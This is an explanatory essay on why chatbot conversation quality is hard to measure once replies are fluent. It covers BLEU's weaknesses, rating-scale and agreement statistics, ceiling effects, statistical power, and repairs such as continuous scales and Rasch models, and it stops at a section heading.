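# Why the quality of open-ended chatbot conversation is hard to measure once responses are fluent

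## How chatbot conversations are judged and what fluency changed

Some chatbot conversations are easy to grade. If a user asks for a table for four at eight o'clock, a grader can check whether the restaurant has the booking. Open-ended conversation (small talk, advice, consolation, an argument about a film) has no single correct response to check a reply against. To compare how well chatbots converse, researchers have long asked people to hold or read conversations and score them, usually from 1 to 5.

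Judging chatbot conversations has become harder as chatbots have improved. An early system might ignore the question or wander off the subject, and almost anyone would mark it down. Current systems rarely make such obvious mistakes. Their replies are nearly always fluent, meaning grammatical, natural and easy to read, whether or not they are true or useful. Raters, the people who judge the replies, disagree a good deal about what makes one good reply better than another.

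### Why there is no answer key

Machine translation researchers use a cheap automatic score called BLEU. For each length from one to four words, a program calculates the share of word sequences in the candidate text that also occur in a human translator's reference text. It combines the four shares by multiplication and lowers the score if the candidate is too short. Dialogue researchers borrowed the method in the early 2010s, using a human reply as the reference.

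*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one speaker suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply declines and proposes something active. The chatbot accepts and mentions that a film about Turing is out. Both replies are sensible, but the chatbot scores 0 because its reply shares no words with the reference. *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (2017) also traces the problem to social conversation lacking the "gold standard" that translation has. Adding more reference replies helps a little, but nobody can list every reasonable answer to a suggestion like this one.

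To measure this failure, Liu and colleagues asked 25 volunteers to score replies from 1 to 5, in casual Twitter exchanges and in technical chat about the Ubuntu operating system. When they split the volunteers randomly into two groups, the groups' scores correlated at about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The four-word version of BLEU correlated with the human scores at 0.34 on Twitter and at 0.12 on Ubuntu, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) later reported a correlation of −0.88, so the systems that people liked less tended to get higher BLEU scores.

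Researchers have discredited BLEU as a measure of conversation quality, but they still use it. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on language generation from 2020 to 2025 and found that BLEU was still the automatic metric reported most often in dialogue papers. They attribute this partly to old datasets. These usually supply one reference reply, and overlap with that reply is quick to compute.

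### The standard human evaluation

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical procedure. A crowdworker, someone who does small paid tasks online, opens a chat window and gets two sentences describing a persona to play. The first message is always "Hi!" and the chat ends once each side has spoken six times. After every chatbot message, the worker marks whether it was engaging, human-like or interesting. At the end, the worker scores the chatbot from 1 to 5 on how much they would like a long conversation with it, how human it sounds, and how interesting it is. The researchers exclude workers who fail quality checks, average the remaining final scores for each chatbot, and rank the chatbots by their averages. For the four related chatbots that Smith and colleagues tested, the average scores on the long-conversation question were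 4.19, 4.02, 3.97 and 3.30.

Researchers can vary nearly every step of judging a chatbot conversation. They can choose different raters. Trained experts tend to agree with each other more than crowdworkers do, but they are hard to recruit, and neither group is necessarily the product's audience. Researchers can also separate the chatting from the rating, and most have done so. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) surveyed 20 papers and found that 16 used what it calls static evaluation, in which a rater reads an excerpt from someone else's conversation. Only two had raters chat with the system themselves. Static evaluation is cheaper, but usually only the last line of the excerpt comes from the chatbot, so a rater can't tell whether the chatbot repeats or contradicts itself.

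Evaluators must also choose whether to score each turn or the whole conversation. Scoring each turn draws attention to small differences, while a final score can reflect patterns that build up over the exchange. Final scores may also give more weight to later turns. In the data from Smith and colleagues, they were more closely related to the ratings of later turns than to those of earlier ones.

The 1-to-5 score is a rating scale, a fixed set of ordered scores from which a rater chooses one for each response or conversation. The rater makes an absolute judgement, comparing each item with their own internal standard. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two responses or conversations together and picks the better one. Smith and colleagues tested five protocols, including both kinds, and found that none was best overall.

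Researchers agree least about what raters should look for. Finch and Choi found 21 differently worded qualities in the 20 papers they surveyed, and 11 of the 21 appeared in only one paper. Fluency was the most common, appearing in nine papers, but those nine used four different scales: 0 to 2, 0 to 3, 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. Papers also used the same word for different qualities. In one paper "consistency" meant that a reply was fluent and grammatical, whereas Finch and Choi use it for the absence of contradictions. "Coherence" meant relevance to the user's message in one paper and, in another, a whole dialogue free of irrelevant or illogical replies. Comparing coherence scores from those two papers would therefore show almost nothing about which chatbot is better.

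Finch and Choi propose merging the 21 dimensions into eight: grammaticality, relevance, informativeness, emotional understanding, engagingness, consistency, proactivity and overall quality. A shared vocabulary would make papers easier to compare, but two people using the same word might still give different scores.

### Agreement, sensitivity and validity

Counting how often raters match is misleading, because two people who give nearly everything a 4 or a 5 will match often by luck. Researchers therefore use an agreement coefficient, a number for how far raters agree beyond chance. A common one is Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines as

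α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

where the expected disagreement is what would arise if the scores had nothing to do with the items. An alpha of 1 means the raters never disagree. An alpha of 0 means they disagree as much as if someone had shuffled the scores and dealt them out at random.

In Krippendorff's small example, two observers, Meg and Owen, mark ten items 0 or 1 and disagree on four, or 40%. Because 14 of their 20 marks are zeros, two marks drawn at random would differ 44.2% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.400/0.442, or 0.095, which is barely better than chance. Alpha can also fall below 0, which, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains, indicates systematic disagreement. For numerical scores, the formula can weight each disagreement by the square of the gap, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. Cohen's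 kappa, which is also very common in this field, compares observed disagreement with chance in the same way but assumes a fixed pair of raters. Alpha can handle any number of raters and missing scores.

Finch and Choi found little agreement between users' scores for chatbot conversations and an expert's. They took 100 conversations between members of the public and a chatbot in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university teams, with 20 conversations at each user score from 1 to 5. One of the two researchers, serving as the expert, then scored the same conversations from the transcripts. Agreement between the expert and the users, measured by kappa, was 0.13. Plain kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement, so they also grouped the scores into low (1–2) and high (3–5), but kappa rose only to 0.22. The expert gave a 5 to three conversations, while the users had given it to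 20. The analysis covers one expert and one chatbot, and Finch and Choi call it preliminary. The low kappa also doesn't show why the scores differed, since carelessness and differences of taste both reduce it.

Sensitivity also matters when choosing a method. It is how readily the method detects a real difference between two systems with a given amount of rating work. In the data from Smith and colleagues, individual scores had standard deviations of roughly 0.8 to 1.3 points, and there were about 68 scores per chatbot. With a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the gap between two averages is about 0.17 points, the same size as the gap between the top two chatbots. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in three. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.17 at the usual 5% significance level would require around 540 rated conversations per chatbot.

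A method is valid if it measures the quality it is said to measure. BLEU gives the same response the same score every time, but it is not a valid measure of conversation. Researchers often don't say which quality a metric is supposed to measure. Yang and colleagues had two people check 50 papers by hand, and the checkers judged that only 21% to 36% of the mentions of an automatic metric stated which quality it measured.

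### What fluency changed

*On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2024) compares replies from an older chatbot and two newer ones. The conversation is about someone who chats with clients online, and the last question is what kind of service they provide. Mitsuku, the older chatbot, answers "Is there only one?" The newer ones, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3, each describe a plausible job. The language model GPT-4 rated all three replies 5 out of 5 for fluency. For relevance, it gave Mitsuku 2 and both newer chatbots 5, so the newer two have identical scores on both scales.

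Mendonça and colleagues then had three experts from their own laboratory check 100 short dialogues that GPT-3.5 had written. The experts found no fluency problems. Their agreement on fluency could not be computed, because Krippendorff's formula divides observed disagreement by expected disagreement, and both were zero. Scripted dialogues may have fewer errors than live chats, but GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and its successors probably write at least as grammatically.

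As early as 2020, grammaticality scores barely differed between the Alexa Prize conversations that users rated lowest and highest. Conversations rated 1 averaged 4.85 for grammaticality and those rated 5 averaged 4.80, whereas relevance rose from 2.20 to 3.30. The grammaticality scores were similar because the team had curated the chatbot's responses by hand, but today one would expect the same from almost any system. Yang and colleagues report a sharp decline in dialogue researchers' use of fluency as a criterion for human raters.

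Raters also agree much less once obvious failures disappear. The volunteers in the study by Liu and colleagues agreed so well partly because the replies covered the whole range of quality. A fifth of the replies were lines from unrelated conversations, and another fifth were written by humans. Raters who see only competent replies have no such easy cases, and have to judge depth, tone, truth and how well the reply suits the person.

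Suppose a user writes, "Didn't get the job. Third one this month." One chatbot answers, "I'm sorry. Three in a month is a lot to take." Another answers, "I'm sorry, that's a hard run. It's worth asking for feedback while they still remember you. Want to go through what they asked in the interview?" Both replies are grammatical and on topic. A rater who imagines wanting comfort will probably find the first kind and the second pushy, while one who imagines needing money for rent may find the first useless. The second reply also assumes an interview the user never mentioned. Some raters would count that as a mistake, some would excuse it, and some wouldn't notice it.

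Such disagreements are common in current data. In *GrowLoop*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) had three experts label 712 replies from four recent models as fatally flawed, poor or good. All three chose the same label for 364 replies, or 51%. The conversations were deliberately tricky, so the figure may not carry over to everyday chat. But the experts disagreed over familiar matters: length and tone, how to read the user's mood, and whether to offer advice at all. Lin and colleagues describe one rater finding a brief reply cold and another finding it suitably restrained, and they hold that neither is wrong in such cases.

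That can't be the whole explanation, because people also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants repeat their pairwise comparisons three days later without seeing their first answers. They chose the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. Still, tastes probably don't change much in three days, so some of the disagreement between raters likely comes from inconsistency in each rater's own judgments.

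### Five remedies and two questions

Researchers have responded in five main ways:

1. Some keep the rating scale and try to repair it, for instance by changing its wording or correcting for harsh and lenient raters.
2. Others give up scores and ask which of two responses or conversations is better.
3. A third approach is to ask narrower questions, either with behaviour labels (yes-or-no marks for one defined fault, such as self-contradiction) or with a rubric, a written list of criteria.
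4. Researchers who regard disagreement as information report how the judgements spread instead of averaging them.
5. The last option is a model judge, a language model that scores or compares responses in place of a person, and by 2025 more language-generation papers used one (46%) than used human raters (43%), according to Yang and colleagues.

Supporters of these methods disagree about whether raters notice faults in fluent text and whether differences between raters cancel out when many votes are pooled. If most raters miss that the interview never came up, a better scale or a side-by-side view will mainly measure more precisely how replies come across, and someone will have to check for specific faults. Pooling should cancel out disagreement if raters are merely inconsistent, in which case more votes will settle which chatbot is better. If raters want different things from a conversation,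 more votes will only show which preference is more common in that rater pool.

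## What a fixed rating scale loses when most responses are good

Ranking chatbots by average score works only if raters use the numbers in a particular way. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, spelled out the conditions using utility theory, the part of economics that represents preferences as numbers. A response's utility is how good a given rater finds it. Researchers see only the whole-number scores that raters turn utilities into, and averaging those scores can rank two chatbots in the wrong order. This risk is greatest when chatbots are close in quality, as they usually are once most responses are good.

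### Scores have an order but no known spacing

A rater who gives one reply a 5 and another a 4 prefers the first, but the scores don't show by how much. The step from 4 to 5 may matter as much to the rater as the step from 3 to 4, or three times as much if they save 5s for exceptional replies. Anyone who averages the scores assumes the steps are equal.

Suppose chatbot A always gets a 4, while chatbot B gets a 5 for 40% of its responses and a 3 for the rest. A has the higher average rating, 4.0 against 3.8. But if the rater values the step from 4 to 5 three times as much as the step from 3 to 4, the scores 3, 4 and 5 correspond to utilities of 3, 4 and 7. B's average utility is then 4.6 and A's is 4, so the rater prefers B.

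Researchers rarely justify the assumption that the steps on a rating scale are equal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a 2019 survey by Amidei, Piwek and Willis, who found that 31 of 38 papers made this assumption and only one gave a reason. It is also common outside language research. In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) checked 94 papers from the 2024 edition of CHI, the leading conference on human–computer interaction. They counted 84 t-tests on ordered scores, which assume equal steps, and ten uses of cumulative link models, which don't. Tests that use only the ranking of the scores were also common. Some statisticians defend averaging when a score combines several related questions, but Syiem and Velloso report broad agreement against averaging answers to a single question, which chatbot evaluators usually do.

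The choice of statistical analysis can change which of two items scores higher. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) compared the star ratings of two films. One film scored higher under a t-test, and the other scored higher under a model designed for ordered scores.

### How rounding can reverse a preference

Rounding distorts ratings even if the steps are equal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine a rater whose utilities run from 0 to 5 and who rounds each one up to the next whole number, so 3.9 becomes 4 and 4.1 becomes 5.

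Suppose half of system X's responses have a utility of 3.9 and get a score of 4, while the other half have a utility of 4.9 and get a 5. X's average utility is 4.4, and its average score is 4.5. System Y's responses all have a utility of 4.1 and get a 5. Y's average score is 0.5 points higher than X's, even though its average utility is 0.3 points lower.

Write u for a response's utility and r for what it gains from rounding up, so that r = ⌈u⌉ − u. E stands for the average over a system's responses. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's Proposition 2 concerns the case where X is truly better, meaning E[u_X] > E[u_Y]. Average scores reverse the preference if

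E[u_X] − E[u_Y] < E[r_Y] − E[r_X]

The worse system scores higher if its extra gain from rounding is larger than the better system's true lead. In the example, X's true lead is 0.3, but rounding adds 0.9 per response to Y and only 0.1 to X, a difference of 0.8, so Y scores higher. Rounding up never adds a full point, so a reversal can happen only when the true gap is smaller than one point. Gaps between good chatbots are usually that small. The top three chatbots tested by Smith and colleagues had average scores within 0.22 points of each other.

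The proposition shows only that reversals are possible. X and Y are unusual because their utilities sit just below and just above the rounding points. If each utility instead followed a bell curve around its stated value, with a standard deviation of half a point, and anything above 5 still got a 5, X would average about 4.67 and Y about 4.57, which is the right order. Real scores vary at least this much, so reversals from rounding are probably rare. But the measured gap in this example is only 0.11, about a third of the true gap, because X's best responses cannot score above 5.

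Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also tested the scale on real raters. Ninety crowdworkers gave scores from 1 to 5 to stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early large language model. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected raters to prefer each larger model to the next smaller one, to prefer human stories to those of the smallest model, and to find human stories about as good as those of the largest. The scores matched two of these five expectations. An alternative method, in which raters estimate the probability that one system is better, matched all five.

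This is weaker evidence of distortion than it looks. Average scores rose with each increase in model size, but two of the three gains, 0.32 and 0.24 points, were not statistically significant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that too little data can't be the reason, because they calculate that their tests had nearly 100% power, meaning they were almost certain to detect gaps of the observed size. Tests with that much power would have shown those gaps to be significant, so the calculation is hard to reconcile with the results. Human stories also scored 0.39 points below the largest model's. The scale may have distorted the raters' preference, or the raters may have liked the model's stories more.

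### Raters who share a scale need not share its endpoints

Averaging scores across raters also assumes that they use the scale the same way. On a scale from 0 to 100, one rater might stay below 10 and another above 90. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, building on a 2003 result by Craig Boutilier, show that researchers can safely combine raters' utilities if all raters agree on the best and worst possible outcomes and on the number assigned to each. Translation researchers can come close to this by showing every rater a correct and an incorrect translation, but nobody can show raters the best possible reply to a message like "Didn't get the job."

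Harshness alone does little to distort comparisons between chatbots if every rater scores every chatbot, because a rater who takes a point off everything lowers each chatbot's score equally. Harshness matters more when each user scores only their own conversation. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) describes bias and variance between users as a known weakness of such scores. A single rater's standard can also drift over time.

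Raters who use different amounts of the scale can distort average scores even when they all judge the same responses. Suppose one rater uses the whole scale and gives response X a 5 and response Y a 2. Two others rarely go below 4, and each gives X a 4 and Y a 5. X has the higher average, 4.33 to 4.00, although two of the three raters prefer Y. We can't tell from the scores whether the first rater feels more strongly or just uses the numbers more freely.

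An average rating is also a good measure only if people value a chatbot by its average response. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give offensive output as a counterexample, because it can make a system unusable however good its other responses are. A company might well reject a chatbot that averages 4.8 but abuses one user in ten thousand.

### The ceiling effect and what it costs

On a 1-to-5 scale, a rater who has given a good reply a 5 cannot give a better one a higher score. Scores then crowd at the top of the scale, a ceiling effect that hides differences among good replies. *ConVAWG* (2026), a study of synthetic dialogues about violence against women and girls, reports an extreme example. Of 171,155 ratings by four model judges, 57.5% were 5 and 89.3% were 4 or higher. For the study's own system, 98.3% were 4 or higher. The scores still showed some differences between systems. On human-likeness,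 the study's system got a 5 for 50.7% of its dialogues, compared with 41.4% for GPT-5.2 and 27.1% for DeepSeek-V4.

Smaller gaps take many more ratings to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly

n = 15.7 × variance ÷ gap²

ratings for each system, where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.4 points takes about 98 ratings per system, and a gap of 0.1 takes about 1,570. Halving the gap quadruples the work.

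Crowding at the top of the scale also shrinks the variance of the ratings, which by itself would reduce the number of ratings needed. But it also shrinks the gap between average scores, usually by enough to outweigh that benefit. The table shows this for pairs of hypothetical systems whose average utilities differ by 0.4. Utilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and raters round up and give a 5 to anything above 5.

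| True averages | Share of 5s | Average scores | Gap in scores | Ratings needed per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 2.9 | 7% and 14% | 3.00 and 3.38 | 0.38 | about 107 |
| 4.1 and 4.5 | 54% and 69% | 4.39 and 4.62 | 0.23 | about 142 |
| 5.1 and 5.5 | 86% and 93% | 4.85 and 4.93 | 0.08 | about 299 |

The typical response from the systems in the last row is better than a 5 requires, so detecting the same difference in quality takes almost three times as many ratings as in the middle of the scale. This is a rough estimate, because the formula assumes that scores are roughly bell-shaped, which isn't true when 90% of them are 5s.

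Most studies are too small to detect such gaps. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) collected 100 conversations for each of four chatbots and calculated that this was enough to reliably detect a gap of 0.40 points, assuming a standard deviation of 1. It acknowledges that smaller true differences could leave its results inconclusive. Samples have not grown much since. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) compares seven voice-based models on a 6-point scale using 776 evaluations, or about 111 per model. With a standard deviation of 1, that would be enough to reliably detect a gap of about 0.38 points.

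Even these figures are optimistic if several people rate the same responses, because their ratings aren't independent. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, simulated evaluations in which responses vary in quality and raters vary in both harshness and taste. With three raters and 100 responses, the most common design in the papers they surveyed, a study had adequate power only if the true gap was at least about a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The simple formula, which treats the 300 ratings as independent, gives 0.23 points. In their survey, 69% of evaluations used 100 responses or fewer.

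A small study can mislead even when it finds a significant difference. If the true gap is 0.1 and only gaps above 0.3 reach significance, every significant result overstates the gap at least threefold, and a few favour the worse system. Many papers don't test for significance. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey in which only 23% of language-generation papers did.

### Why measured agreement can fall when raters agree as often as before

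Crowded scores also distort the usual measures of agreement. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement depends on how often each rater gives each verdict. Suppose two raters accept or reject 100 responses and agree on 84 of them.

| | Each rater accepts 50 | Each rater accepts 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 42 | 82 |
| Both reject | 42 | 2 |
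| They disagree | 16 | 16 |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.68 | 0.11 |

The raters agree equally often in both columns, but chance agreement of 82% leaves little room to do better.

The same two raters could produce both columns without becoming less careful or changing their standards. Suppose, for simplicity, that each response is either acceptable or not, and that each rater independently misjudges about 9% of them. If half of the responses are acceptable, the expected result is the first column, and if 98.5% are, it is the second. The fall in kappa from 0.68 to 0.11 would then come entirely from better responses.

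In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), two tax-law specialists scored a language model's summaries of 28 legal issues. On the form of the summaries, they gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. Their averages, 4.86 and 4.93, imply that one specialist gave four 4s and the other gave two, never to the same summary, and that every other score was a 5. If they had assigned those 4s at random, they would have overlapped on only 0.3 summaries on average. The scores therefore can't show whether the specialists share a standard for what makes a summary weaker.

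Statisticians disagree about whether low kappa values reflect a flaw in the statistic. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), Gwet objects that kappa's formula for chance agreement assumes that raters assign every rating at random. Kraemer and colleagues hold that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the items are very alike. Their view seems more useful for good chatbots. In the simplified example with 98.5% acceptable responses, about nine in ten of a rater's rejections are mistakes, so a low kappa is a fair sign that one rater's rejection is weak evidence of a bad response.

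Some researchers switch to a coefficient that ignores how common each verdict is. *RupeeBias* (2026), in which reviewers accepted nearly all of a set of translations, reports an adjusted kappa instead of the standard one. The adjusted kappa depends only on the observed agreement and the number of categories. For two categories it is twice the observed agreement minus 1, which gives 0.68 in both columns of the table. But two raters who each accepted 90 of 100 responses at random would get 0.64, nearly as high. Reporting agreement on rejections separately is more informative. In the first column, the second rater also rejected 42 of the 50 responses that the first rater rejected, compared with 2 of 10 in the second column.

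None of this explains the disagreement among the three experts in the study by Lin and colleagues, because their 51% agreement is not corrected for chance. Researchers need evidence beyond an agreement coefficient to tell whether such disagreement reflects carelessness or different ideas of a good reply.

### What finer scales would fix

Finer scales reduce rounding error. In the reversal example, X and Y both average 4.5 with half-point steps, but with tenth-point steps X correctly averages higher, at 4.4 to Y's 4.1. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales, such as 0 to 100, partly for this reason. *The Visual Analogue Scale for Rating, Ranking and Paired-Comparison (VAS-RRP)* argues that marking a point on a line lets people make distinctions that three to seven categories would hide.

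A finer scale doesn't guarantee equal steps. A rater may feel that going from 90 to 95 is a much bigger improvement than going from 50 to 55. Changing the analysis may help more than a finer scale. *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) used a model that assumes a continuous hidden quality and estimates the points at which raters move from one score to the next. In the paper's simulations, this model detected differences more often than one that assumes equal steps, and it did about as well with 50 responses as the equal-step model did with 100. However, if nearly every score is a 5, the ratings give even this model little information about differences in quality.

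Adding points to the scale won't make raters use its endpoints the same way either, since some raters stay below 10 or above 90. It also won't fix a low kappa if most verdicts still fall in one category, and raters will match exactly less often as the number of possible scores grows.

The evidence is mixed on whether a longer scale reduces the ceiling effect. In *Designing questionnaires*, Dell-Kuster, Sanjuan and colleagues (2014) analysed answers from 2,400 patients at a Swiss hospital, who each answered five questions on two scales. When asked whether they would return, 73% chose the top answer out of four, and 67% chose the top score on an 11-point scale. The difference was much larger for a question about nurses' explanations, where 80% chose the top answer out of three but only 48% chose the top score on the 11-point scale. Many patients had moved down only slightly, as 81% still chose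 one of the top three scores on the longer scale. The longer scale also made each patient's answers to the five questions more consistent with one another. This could be because it captured real differences in satisfaction, but it could also be because some patients never give a 10.

Adding points to a rating scale doesn't help if the judge finds no faults in the responses. In *Preserving What Matters* (2026), a model judge scored summaries by five systems on a scale from 1 to 10. The systems' averages differed by at most 0.412 points on each of the three public test sets, and every system averaged at least 9.972 on the criterion for invented content. Dell-Kuster and colleagues concluded that their longer scale had not substantially reduced the ceiling effect, and they suggest asking about specific events instead of general satisfaction.

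## The case for keeping rating scales and repairing them

Many faults of rating scales come from careless use. Researchers average ordered scores as if the steps were equal, collect too few scores, and leave raters to guess what a 4 means. Defenders of scales can reasonably ask researchers to fix these habits before rejecting scales, because scores have advantages that comparisons lack. Scores take less work to collect, since ranking ten chatbots takes ten sets of scores, while comparing every pair takes 45 sets of comparisons. They also measure how good a system is. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot needs to know if it is good enough, and a chatbot can beat a poor predecessor without being good enough to release.

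These advantages persuaded the organisers of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, to replace comparisons with scores from 0 to 100 in 2017. According to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, a trial the year before had shown that the two methods ranked systems very similarly, and the scores also gave an absolute measure of quality.

Scores can show that two responses are about equally good. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two language models judge pairs of responses. When the models scored each response separately on a 10-point scale, the average gaps were only 0.19 and 0.36 points, and neither model scored one set of responses significantly higher. When asked to choose, the same models still picked winners, and they often picked differently when asked again. People may behave differently, but a forced choice alone can't show that a preference is slight.

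Averaging several raters' scores reduces noise. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), the reliability of one person's scores was only 0.49 to 0.55, where 1 means no rater error, while the averaged scores were acceptably reliable. If raters' errors are independent, averaging four raters' scores raises reliability from 0.5 to 0.8.

### Continuous scales

*Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) compared four ways of judging chatbot replies, with 40 crowdworkers for each. The workers judged the readability and coherence of three chatbots' replies in 50 Reddit conversations. One group used a scale from 1 to 6. Two groups gave each reply a number from 0 to 999, relative to a human reply that already had a value. That value was always 100 for one group, and a program calculated it for the other.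 The fourth group ranked the replies from best to worst.

The table shows how consistent the raters were, measured by the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from the replies and not from the raters. The last column shows how closely readability and coherence scores tracked each other.

| Method | Consistency, readability | Consistency, coherence | Correlation between the two qualities |
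|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 1 to 6 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Relative to a human reply fixed at 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Relative to a human reply with a calculated value | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Ranking | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Santhanam and Shaikh conclude that continuous scales produce more consistent ratings than Likert scales or ranking. Both of their continuous versions showed raters a human reply with a number attached, which was either fixed at 100 or calculated. The conclusion clearly holds for the fixed number, but raters given the calculated one were slightly less consistent about coherence than those who used the 1-to-6 Likert scale. The gain may also come from the shared reference reply rather than the finer scale. Rating took longer too, at about 43 minutes per rater compared with 33.

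The last column is more worrying. A reply can be easy to read and still be off topic, and raters who used the 1-to-6 scale gave nearly unrelated scores for readability and relevance. When raters were given a reference number, the two scores became very closely related. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on a number offered beforehand. If they are right, some of the extra consistency comes from raters relying on the same number, and the scores may be a less valid measure of either quality.

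### Correcting for harsh and careless raters

*Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* combines a 0-to-100 scale with two more repairs: agreement statements and standardised scores. Crowdworkers chatted with chatbots and marked how far they agreed with statements about each one, for example that it stayed on topic. The researchers then subtracted each worker's average from that worker's scores and divided by the worker's standard deviation, so that a harsh worker's 60 can count for as much as a lenient worker's 85.

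The other repair was a hidden test in which one chatbot in each batch of six gave random replies, with some phrases swapped for unrelated ones. The researchers excluded every worker who didn't score that chatbot significantly below the others. Between 30% and 44% of workers failed, and pairs of failing workers agreed at close to random levels.

When the researchers repeated the experiment, the ten chatbots' overall scores correlated with the first set at 0.969. For 82% of pairs, the two runs led to the same conclusion about whether one chatbot was significantly better. This is strong evidence that repaired rating scales can produce repeatable scores, but these chatbots were fairly easy to rank because the best and worst were more than three-quarters of a standard deviation apart. The hidden test removes careless workers, but it doesn't show that the rest can make fine distinctions, since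 spotting random replies is much easier than telling two good chatbots apart.

Standardising each worker's scores assumes that all workers saw conversations of similar quality. A worker who happened to get the best chatbots would look lenient, and the correction would wrongly lower their scores.

The many-facet Rasch model deals with this by estimating the quality of responses and the severity of raters together. For any two neighbouring scores, such as 4 and 5, it assumes that

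log(probability of the higher score ÷ probability of the lower score) = response quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies this formula to ratings of summaries from 1 to 5. A criterion's difficulty is high if few summaries do well on it. Each step from one score to the next has its own threshold, which shows how hard that step is, so the steps don't have to be equal.

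Suppose a response has a quality of 2, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5, and the threshold between 4 and 5 is 1. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds of a 5 over a 4 are 1, so a 5 is about 2.7 times as likely as a 4. For a strict rater with a severity of 1.5, the log-odds are −1, so a 4 is about 2.7 times as likely as a 5. Under the model, one rater's 4 and another's 5 can therefore be evidence of the same quality. This adjustment requires overlapping ratings. If each user scores a single conversation that nobody else judges, a 2 could reflect a harsh user or a bad conversation.

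Shin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, used a Rasch model to study CodeHelp, a chatbot that helps students debug code. Two experts judged 249 exchanges on five criteria, answering yes or no. Four of the criteria also allowed "partial", which the researchers counted as a no, so only two verdicts remained and the formula needed no threshold. The experts' estimated severities were −0.036 and +0.036, which means that if the more lenient expert approved a response half the time, the stricter one would approve it about 48% of the time. The experts had trained together and discussed practice cases, and the model had almost no difference in severity to correct.

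The experts still disagreed about individual exchanges, with low to moderate values of Cohen's kappa. Shin and colleagues attribute this to lopsided verdicts, which can lower kappa even when raters usually agree. That could explain the low values for the accuracy of the guidance, which the experts approved in almost 90% of exchanges. It is a poor explanation for their disagreement about whether the chatbot had identified the student's mistake, because they judged that it had in about half of exchanges. They probably differed over which exchanges met that criterion, and correcting for each expert's severity can't resolve that.

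The model also estimates how hard each criterion is to meet. The estimated baseline chance of approval was 19% for identifying the mistake and 82% for accurate guidance. A single average would hide this weakness in diagnosis. But the estimates fit the raw verdicts poorly. The experts approved the relevance of the guidance least often, in about 40% of exchanges, yet the model ranks that criterion as easier than identifying the mistake. Because both experts judged every exchange on every criterion, the model's ranking should roughly match the ranking by raw approval rates. Since it doesn't, the difficulty estimates should be treated with caution.

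Researchers can also use Rasch models to check whether a scale works. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine language models answered ten questions about the hatefulness of social media comments. On the question about violence, the models agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, but the thresholds were out of order. Some steps up the scale were easier than the steps below them, so at least one middle answer was never the most likely choice. The researchers who built the dataset had found a similar fault in people's answers to a question about genocide, and they reduced its five options to two. That repair made the scale coarser, whereas advocates of continuous scales recommend finer ones.

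A severity correction is also limited because it treats each rater as equally harsh towards every response. For the user who didn't get the job, a rater who values comfort and one who values advice may prefer opposite replies but give the same average score. The correction would treat them as equally severe and would not remove their disagreement. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that researchers in the Rasch tradition treat a poor fit between the model and the ratings as information about the raters, the questions or the quality being measured, and don't adjust the model to remove it.

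### Choosing and training raters

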